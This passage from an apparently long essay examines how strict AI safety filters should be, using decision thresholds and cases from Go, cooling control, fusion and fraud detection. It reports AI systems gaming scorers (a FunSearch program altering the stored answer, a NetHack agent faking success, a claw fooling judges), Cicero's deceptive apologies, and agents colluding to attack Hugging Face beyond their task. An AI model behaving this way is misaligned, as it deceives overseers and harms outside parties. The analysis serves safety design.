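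Experts had thought some of these results hopeless. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought one of them, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu, however, found it "not so surprising, perhaps" that the famous Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture was false, although he wondered how the model had shown it.

AI does not seem to overturn conjectures unusually often. Counterexamples made up 78 of the 372 results in the October release, or 21%. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A filter that let the model only confirm what experts believed might have blocked about a fifth of the results, or fewer if experts already doubted some of the disproved conjectures. Most of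 the value came from proving things that people had failed to prove.

The methods were also more familiar than the results. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". A likelihood filter that scored each step separately might have allowed both solutions, because the technique was in the literature. A filter that scored how likely a specialist was to try the technique on that particular problem would probably have blocked its use.

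A proof checker can determine exactly whether a proof is correct, but it doesn't measure the other things mathematicians care about. The contributor to the *Remarks* expects some geometers to be a little disappointed, because a proof would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools and the disproof brings none. Henry Wilton, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, expects that checking and digesting the October papers will take months, and argues that releasing so many at once damages a community that uses open problems to organise its work. Henry Bradford worries that talented young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

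Even an exact score can fail if the system can interfere with the program that computes it. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, a language model writes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. On the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line, it produced the largest improvement in the lower bound in 20 years. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones, and that one found where the computer stored the answer used for comparison and changed it. The cap sets themselves were easy to verify, so this cheating did not undermine the discovery.

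### Cooling data centres

Data centre cooling has a good performance measure, the energy used for each unit of cooling, but an overheated room could take down services that millions of people use. Google introduced AI control in stages. From 2016, a system recommended cooling settings, and operators vetted them and carried them out themselves, so the operators acted as an approval filter. They learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but found that the process took too much effort and supervision.

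*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced it. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions it isn't confident are good, then picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that meets the operators' safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a second set of constraints before acting on it. If the AI breaks a constraint, the controls switch to a neutral state, and operators can return to the conventional rules at any time. Both fallbacks keep the cooling running, whereas a chatbot's refusal leaves the task undone.

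The system used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline when it launched, and around 30% less nine months later. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the plant's operators, said it was "amazing" to see the system learn to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed inside the building. The system could do something unfamiliar within its constraints because they evidently did not require it to copy the operators' usual settings.

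Gamble and Gao acknowledge that the limits reduced the energy savings. They deliberately confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which they describe as a "risk/reward trade off in terms of energy reductions", and planned to widen the range for greater savings. They don't estimate how much more energy a wider range would have saved. The 30% saving is evidence that a confined system can still be very useful, but without knowing whether a wider range would have saved 31% or 45%, we can't tell whether the limits prevented a small or large additional saving.

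Two features of the design could make the lost savings hard to discover. The system makes one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, so a single site would need more than 46 years to make as many decisions as AlphaGo Zero played practice games in three days. The confidence check also blocks actions the system is unsure about. Blocked actions produce no new data, so the system may never become confident enough to try them. People would then have to widen the range or arrange a supervised test.

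### A strategy that strained the machine

Engineers at a fusion laboratory had the opposite experience because they left out an obvious limit. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot gas, or plasma, in place. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the coils. Physicists had spent years designing conventional controllers for this job. Martin Riedmiller, who led the research, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the network's first success kept the plasma stable for two seconds, and that the physicists were in awe "because they thought it wasn't possible".

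The network had controlled the plasma with coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the network had found a new control strategy, but asked the team never to use that strategy again in case something broke. The team retrained the network without access to those coils, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

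A likelihood filter would have blocked the strategy, since no engineer would have used the coils that way. A harm filter that defined failure as losing control of the plasma would have allowed it. The physicists were wrong about what was possible but right about the danger, and they identified a particular kind of damage that an engineer could measure. Banning the coils was a hard filter, but it seems to have sacrificed little because the network found another way to do the job after retraining. The robots that trained inside a safety filter similarly learned tactics that worked within it. Dharna and colleagues don't compare the two versions' performance.

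### Discoveries and exploits

The physicists could recognise the danger because they knew the machine, but surprising results often show no clear sign of danger. In March 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn left a program running to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. The program combined simulated lasers, beam splitters and other laboratory parts, largely at random, and calculated what each arrangement would produce. It saved useful arrangements and used them as parts in later designs.

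Krenn had allowed the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons linked in three possible ways. He assumed that the most complex state it could make had 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later he found that it had made one with 10, which he had thought impossible. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, he understood how. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair, but the program's design put the photons in a quantum superposition of all four coming from the first crystal and all four coming from the second. He hadn't counted the crystal they came from as an extra property that could be entangled.

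The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s and applied it where nobody had used it before. Krenn and his colleagues worked out the general principle by hand and later found that it connected quantum experiments with graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Several other groups have since observed some of the predicted effects in the laboratory.

Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play NetHack, a video game set in a dungeon. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mould and ate it, which made its character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance at random. Often, a monster beside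 the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success.

Both systems exceeded a limit that researchers had believed in. A filter that rejected any result above the expected maximum would have blocked both, and one that relied on the score would have allowed both. The researchers could tell them apart only by working out how each system had got its result. For NetHack, a simple extra check would have been enough, if someone had thought of it, because an agent on the first level can't have met the real Oracle.

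A human judge doesn't remove the problem if the system can influence what the judge sees, so an independent check needs information that the system has not learned to control. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched short clips of a robot claw and chose the ones where it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

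Krenn also had time, which filters rarely allow for. His program's design could wait for days without harm, but blocking it permanently would have lost the discovery. When an action can wait, referring it to an expert loses much less than forbidding it. A plasma controller, however, has to act at once.

The difficulty of a task also affects how far to trust a success. Suppose that a system completes a task honestly with probability *s* and passes by a trick with probability *e*, never both. The share of its successes that are real is then

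s / (s + e).

The table uses invented rates to compare a weak check, which a trick passes in 1% of attempts, with a strong one, which a trick passes in 0.01%.

| Chance of honest success | Real successes, weak check | Real successes, strong check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weak check is good enough for an easy task, but when the chance of an honest success is 1 in 10,000, nearly every success that passes the check is a trick. People most want superhuman systems for problems that are very hard to solve honestly, so a check that worked on easier problems may be useless there. Mathematicians can accept strange solutions to very hard problems because a proof checker makes *e* extremely small, as long as they are careful about the statement it checks.

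### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, many AI agents at OpenAI were in the situation described in the table's last row. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through a given weakness. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the weakness could not be used to break in, so an agent could pass them only by cheating.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised joint projects to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Agents joined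 in even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. The investigators had to rely on often-unreliable AI agents to analyse much of the material, so the details are less certain than the overall scale.

This cooperation was novel, and METR found that it let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The same kind of cooperation could be very valuable in a project that people had approved. A filter that blocks unprecedented behaviour would have correctly blocked it in this case, but would also block it in an approved project.

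A harm filter could have stopped the attack for a better reason, using a simple rule that agents must not enter systems outside the test. An approval filter should have stopped it too, since any reasonable reviewer would have rejected it. The incident is therefore strong evidence for having a filter on such agents, but it helps little in deciding how conservative the filter should be. The messages agents sent each other before the attack would have been harder to judge, because a single message may look harmless and in many systems is ordinary work. A filter that checks actions one at a time could let hundreds of these messages through before any of them mentions an attack.

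### Useful work and lost novelty

The benchmark also shows how a filter can make a system less useful for ordinary work. The agents were assigned to write attacks on test programs. A safeguard that refused all attack code would have prevented the break-in, but it would also have blocked the evaluation and the routine work of people who test their own networks with permission. A rule limiting which systems the agents could access would have prevented the break-in and still allowed this work. Biology has a similar problem, because the same laboratory method may help make a vaccine or a weapon. A safeguard that refuses a whole topic can deny a vaccine researcher help with a procedure that has been in textbooks for years.

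Losing this kind of help is different from losing a novel action. A false-block rate mostly measures the first kind of loss, because most requests are familiar. Suppose a classifier checks a million safe actions by language-model agents, of which 100 are novel. It blocks 90 of the novel actions and 0.4% of the familiar ones, or about 4,000. Its overall false-block rate is 0.409%. If it had allowed every novel action, the rate would have been 0.400%, a difference most buyers would ignore.

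Whether they should ignore it depends on what the novel actions are worth. If each familiar block wastes $1 of someone's time, those blocks cost about $4,000. If each blocked novel action was worth $1,000 more than the best permitted alternative, the 90 novel blocks cost $90,000. If the novel actions were more like Move 37, with good conventional substitutes, each might be worth only $10 more, and the 90 blocks would cost $900 even though the false-block rate is the same.

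Some evidence also suggests that a language-model classifier can raise false alarms because text is unfamiliar. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a system called Rainbow Teaming to search for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers, and used a safety classifier to score the answers. The search found prompts so unlike normal text that the classifier began to label safe answers as unsafe. The team switched to a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to fool. Because the search was looking for whatever scored highest, it probably found far more of these errors than ordinary use would, so the result doesn't show how common they are.

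Language models that act as judges can also accept false claims too easily. In another project, ACES, one model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first began to add comments claiming that simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second copied the claims into its labels. ACES solved this by hiding the comments from the second model. Designers of a filter for agents must likewise decide whether it should read an agent's explanation of an unusual action. The explanation may be the only way to see why the action is sensible, but it may also be false.

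Designers who treat silence as a safe fallback should also check what the system does after a block. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, wrote messages to other players that honestly reflected its plans, and a filter then removed any that would hurt its position. When Cicero intended to betray someone, the filter sometimes rejected every candidate message, so Cicero sent nothing. According to Markus Zijlstra, it quite often began the next round by apologising for not having seen the player's message in time. Players often believed this and went on cooperating. Each silence seemed harmless, but together with the false apology it misled people more effectively than a blunt message could have.

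Researchers can find out what novelty a filter removes by running the same system with and without it. Sumeet Batra and colleagues did something similar with a simulated humanoid robot. The usual training setup ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, because it has presumably fallen. This saves computing time and makes learning more stable. The team removed the rule and searched for as many different ways of moving as possible. The robot immediately dropped to the ground and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands up and barely touching the ground with its feet. The researchers had assumed that it couldn't move without its feet touching the ground.

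The experiment reveals a way of moving that the height rule had hidden, but it doesn't show whether anyone would want it. A robot that slides on its hips might be useful in a low tunnel but not on a staircase. Dharna and colleagues don't put a value on the new gait, and Gamble and Gao don't put one on the cooling methods outside their limits. For KataGo, researchers could estimate how much the passing filter weakened the program by playing the filtered version against the unfiltered one a thousand times. An equivalent test in a working data centre would mean taking the actions the limits are meant to prevent.

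## Setting the threshold and testing the filter

A filter's threshold should depend on how much a good action gains and how much a harmful one loses. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is harmful. If the action is good, allowing it gains G over the best permitted alternative. If it is harmful, allowing it loses L compared with the same alternative. On average, allowing it is worth

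(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Blocking is worth zero, because the system then takes the alternative. The filter should therefore block when the average is negative, which happens when

p > G / (G + L).

Doctors have a version of this rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the classic model recommends treating a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who is not. If blocking is the treatment, B is the loss it prevents and H is the gain it gives up, so the two formulas are the same.

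The table applies the rule to an unusual action with a 2% chance of harm.

| Possible loss | Block if the risk exceeds | Average result of allowing the action |
|---|---|---|
| L = G | 50% | Gains 0.96 G |
| L = 10 G | 9.1% | Gains 0.78 G |
| L = 100 G | 0.99% | Loses 1.02 G |
| L = 1,000 G | 0.1% | Loses 19.02 G |

If an unusual action in a game has a 98% chance of being an improvement and a 2% chance of being a mistake, the filter should allow it, because a bad move may lose about as much as a good one gains. The filter should stop an equally unusual action with the same odds in a chemical plant, where a mistake could destroy a reactor worth 1,000 times the gain.

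Rarity matters mainly because it makes *p* hard to estimate. If two equally credible estimates put the risk at 0.01% and 1%, the average is about 0.5%, so the plant's filter should block the action even though one estimate is far below the threshold. It takes about 3,000 harmless trials to be 95% confident that a risk is below 0.1%. A new action has no such record, so when the possible loss is this large, the filter should allow the action only if a good simulation or a physical limit provides the missing evidence.

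### Measuring gains and losses

G and L must use the same baseline. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example with credit card payments. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud.

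For a $100 payment, approval is therefore $22 better than refusal if the payment is legitimate and $120 worse if it is fraudulent, so the threshold for the chance of fraud is 22/142, or 15%. For a $10,000 payment, it is 220/10,240, or 2.1%. A payment with a 3% chance of fraud should go through at $100 but not at $10,000. Using a single risk threshold for every action would lead to the wrong decision in one of these cases.

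A filter's score also may not be a probability. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of risk into a score from 0 to 100 for requests by AI agents. Before applying the break-even rule to such a score, a designer has to find out how often actions with each score are harmful. If the score already rises with the harm's severity, using it as *p* would count severity twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of similar double counting in medicine.

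When Ali and colleagues varied the threshold on synthetic requests, the strictest setting prevented 99.91% of attacks but denied 89.91% of legitimate requests. The loosest prevented 73.65% of attacks and denied 3.60% of legitimate requests. If 1% of requests are attacks, the strictest setting is better than the loosest only when a successful attack is more than about 325 times as harmful as a wrongly denied request.

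Changing what the filter checks can help more than moving its threshold. The team wrote a filter with two fixed rules for AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Messages and payments could go only to destinations the user had named or that appeared in the organisation's directory, and high-risk actions such as deletions had to match a word in the user's request. The filter blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that involved changing or sending something, and left 91 of 97 user tasks unaffected. The team replayed recorded actions, so the test doesn't show how a live agent would respond to a refusal.

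### Testing before blocking

A designer can measure what a filter would cost before giving it the power to block:

1. Run the system in a simulator, or on tasks where people can reverse mistakes, and log every proposed action without blocking any.
2. Record the filter's score for each action, its probability under the human prior and the best alternative the filter would have permitted.
3. Sample the actions the filter would have stopped, including all or most of the rare ones, and some that it would have allowed.
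4. Estimate the outcome of each sampled action and its alternative, using something other than the system's own score.
5. Report false blocks and the cost of blocking separately for common and rare actions.

Commercial tools already support part of this process. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that checks an agent's real requests against a rule without enforcing it, and counts the decisions the rule would have changed. AWS recommends collecting days or weeks of data, then checking samples with high, middling and low scores before choosing a threshold. According to its guide, a sustained count of zero means that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. But that is only weak evidence that the rule won't block novel actions, because a log of 10,000 actions has about a 90% chance of missing an action that occurs once in 100,000.

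Real traffic may also contain few attacks, so the designer needs to test dangerous actions separately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests having a separate team try to defeat the safeguards, with advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

Once a filter starts blocking, nobody sees what the blocked actions would have done. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe handled this problem in fraud detection. In an illustrative case, the filter flags 100,000 payments, and the company lets a random 5% through. Each payment let through represents 20 flagged payments, so if 4,000 of those 5,000 prove fraudulent, about 80,000 of the flagged payments were fraudulent and 20,000 legitimate.

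Stripe's method releases a larger share of borderline payments than of obvious frauds, and weights each released payment by the inverse of its chance of release. A company can set a monthly budget for the fraud it lets through this way. For novel actions, a designer could release more of the actions with a large estimated gain, provided that any harm is small and reversible. A chemical plant, for example, shouldn't allow dangerous actions at random to improve its statistics.

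### A log of 10,000 actions

Suppose an AI controls the heating, watering and vents in a simulated greenhouse. Over 10,000 actions, it takes 100 that growers would choose less than once in 1,000 times. The team classes these as rare and the other 9,900 as common. A harmful action costs $1,000 more in damaged plants than the best permitted alternative.

The filter would have stopped 60 common actions and 80 rare ones. The team runs long simulations for all 80 rare actions and 20 of the common ones. Five of the 20 common actions are harmful, so the team estimates that 15 of the 60 are. It also checks the 20 rare actions that the filter would have allowed, and one in five of the allowed common actions.

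| | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions | 9,880 | 90 | 9,970 |
| Safe actions stopped | 45 | 71 | 116 |
| False-block rate | 0.5% | 79% | 1.2% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Damage prevented | $15,000 | $9,000 | $24,000 |
| Value lost through false blocks | $90 | $18,620 | $18,710 |
| Net benefit of blocking | $14,910 | −$9,620 | $5,290 |

In the last column, the filter wrongly stops only about one safe action in a hundred and prevents more damage than it costs. But it would have stopped nine of the ten safe rare actions that were each worth $2,000 more than their best alternative. These nine account for $18,000 of the $18,710 lost. The other 62 safe rare actions it stopped were worth only about $10 each.

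The team should therefore let the filter block common actions but not rare ones. The team could allow all 80 flagged rare actions, or refer them to a grower who runs further simulations at $50 per action. Suppose the grower would stop eight of the nine harmful actions, but also one of the valuable ones and five of those worth $10. The next table compares the choices with allowing all 80, for three possible costs of a harmful action.

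| Treatment of the 80 flagged rare actions | Harm costs $1,000 | Harm costs $10,000 | Harm costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refer | $1,950 | $73,950 | $793,950 |
| Block | −$9,620 | $71,380 | $881,380 |

If a harmful action costs $1,000, referral is best and blocking is worst. At $100,000, blocking is best because the one harmful action the grower would miss costs more than all the valuable actions are worth.

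This decision depends heavily on a few estimates. If the simulator overrated four of the nine valuable actions and they are really worth nothing, blocking at $1,000 would still do worse than allowing everything, but if it overrated five, blocking would do slightly better. The team should recheck those nine in a different simulator or a small part of a real greenhouse before trusting the result. It should also check more of the allowed common actions, because its one-in-five sample contained only one harmful action. That suggests about five in all, but the true number could be close to 30.

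### When referral helps

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds on the probability of disease for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between. A filter can likewise allow low-risk actions, block high-risk ones and refer the rest for further review.

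Let a reviewer stop a harmful action with probability *s* and wrongly stop a good one with probability *f*, at a cost of *c* per review. Review is better than allowing the action when

p > (f × G + c) / (f × G + s × L),

and better than blocking it when

p < ((1 − f) × G − c) / ((1 − f) × G + (1 − s) × L).

Suppose a good action gains $1,000, a harmful one loses $100,000, and each review costs $50. If the reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions and 10% of good ones, referral is worthwhile when the risk of harm is between 0.17% and 7.8%. A reviewer who can't tell good actions from harmful ones adds only cost and delay. If the reviewer stops half of each, for example, referral is worthwhile only when the risk is both above 1.09% and below 0.89%, which is impossible.

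The reviewer therefore needs information that the filter didn't have. In Go, a deeper search of the position after Move 37 would have been more useful than the experts' first reaction. A cooling engineer could try a new setting in one room for an hour. The reviewer also needs the power to act on what they learn. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes both understanding and control conditions for effective oversight, and notes that human intervention brings its own risks.

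Referring more actions can make the system less safe if it exhausts the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then became steadily less reliable. The test set contained 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the filter referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions. An attacker could also send 50 harmless actions before a malicious one. This attack succeeded 40% of the time if the filter referred most routine actions, but never if it referred about a quarter of them. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so these percentages are not a sound basis for staffing decisions.

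Reviewers may also disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. Asking reviewers to estimate specific outcomes, such as whether a command will delete unsaved work, should produce more consistent answers than asking whether an action feels risky.

An AI is also unreliable at deciding when to ask for help unless developers have tested and trained it to do so. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that if review always gives the right answer, the system should refer a decision when its chance of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, that threshold is 25%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and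 told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. By their estimate, GPT-5-mini referred half its decisions when the chance of error was about 47%, whereas Llama 3.3 70B would have referred more than half even with no chance of error.

After training on worked cost calculations, one model chose correctly in almost every test, but only about 84% of the time when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure. Models can evidently learn the rule, but they still need a reliable estimate of the risk, which is hard to get for a new action.

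### Requiring an explanation

A filter could block any unusual action that the system can't explain. This rule would block few valuable actions if most of them have reasons that people can follow. The argument for this is that people have understood most strategies discovered by AI once someone explained them properly. Poker players, for example, now understand why very large bets work.

Chess experiments give this some support. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and used them to choose positions for four top grandmasters to study. All four improved at solving such positions.

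KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can explain intuitive moves like Move 37 this way, and suspects that any verbal account would satisfy people's curiosity without giving the real reason. Requiring a verbal reason for every unusual move could therefore block many good moves. It could also favour systems that are good at inventing reasons.

Evidence that people can check may be more useful than a verbal reason. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used a strong program to score 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals. Their play hardly changed after they saw AlphaGo's moves in 2016. It improved after October 2017, when open-source programs let them see the expected replies to any move and the estimated chance of winning after each. Professionals on military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve. Those with access improved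 in the first 50 moves, with no visible change from move 51 to move 140. This fits the developer's view that some judgements are hard to pass on.

A Go program could meet such a requirement by showing the likely continuations and its estimate for each, and the reviewer could check them with a different program. This would probably have been enough for Move 37. In the games where KataGo did not defend its endangered rings of stones, its estimates would have been confident but wrong, so the reviewer would have needed to try replies that KataGo had not searched.

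Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that explanations have generally not improved people's oversight of algorithms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. A designer can test whether a system's explanations help reviewers by having them judge a mix of good and harmful actions, with and without the explanations. If the explanations raise approval of both kinds equally, they are persuading reviewers without helping them tell good actions from harmful ones.

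### Signs of a badly set threshold

A filter is probably too strict if:

- randomly released actions that it would have blocked cause harm less often than the break-even rule allows
- reviewers approve nearly everything it refers, yet still catch dangerous actions that the designer has planted among the referrals
- the system does no better with the filter than the conventional method it replaced, but much better without it in simulation
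- users switch the filter off or find ways around it, as *Parallax* (2026) says people did with overly aggressive antivirus software.

It is probably too loose if:

- actions just below the threshold cause harm more often than the break-even rule allows
- planted attacks get through, or real accidents follow actions that it scored as safe
- the system's measured score keeps rising while an independent measure of the result stays flat or falls
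- its threshold has stayed the same since the system gained access to something more valuable or harder to repair.

Some filters, like the one in the maze experiment, show signs from both lists. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. To reduce both, the designer has to give the filter better information.
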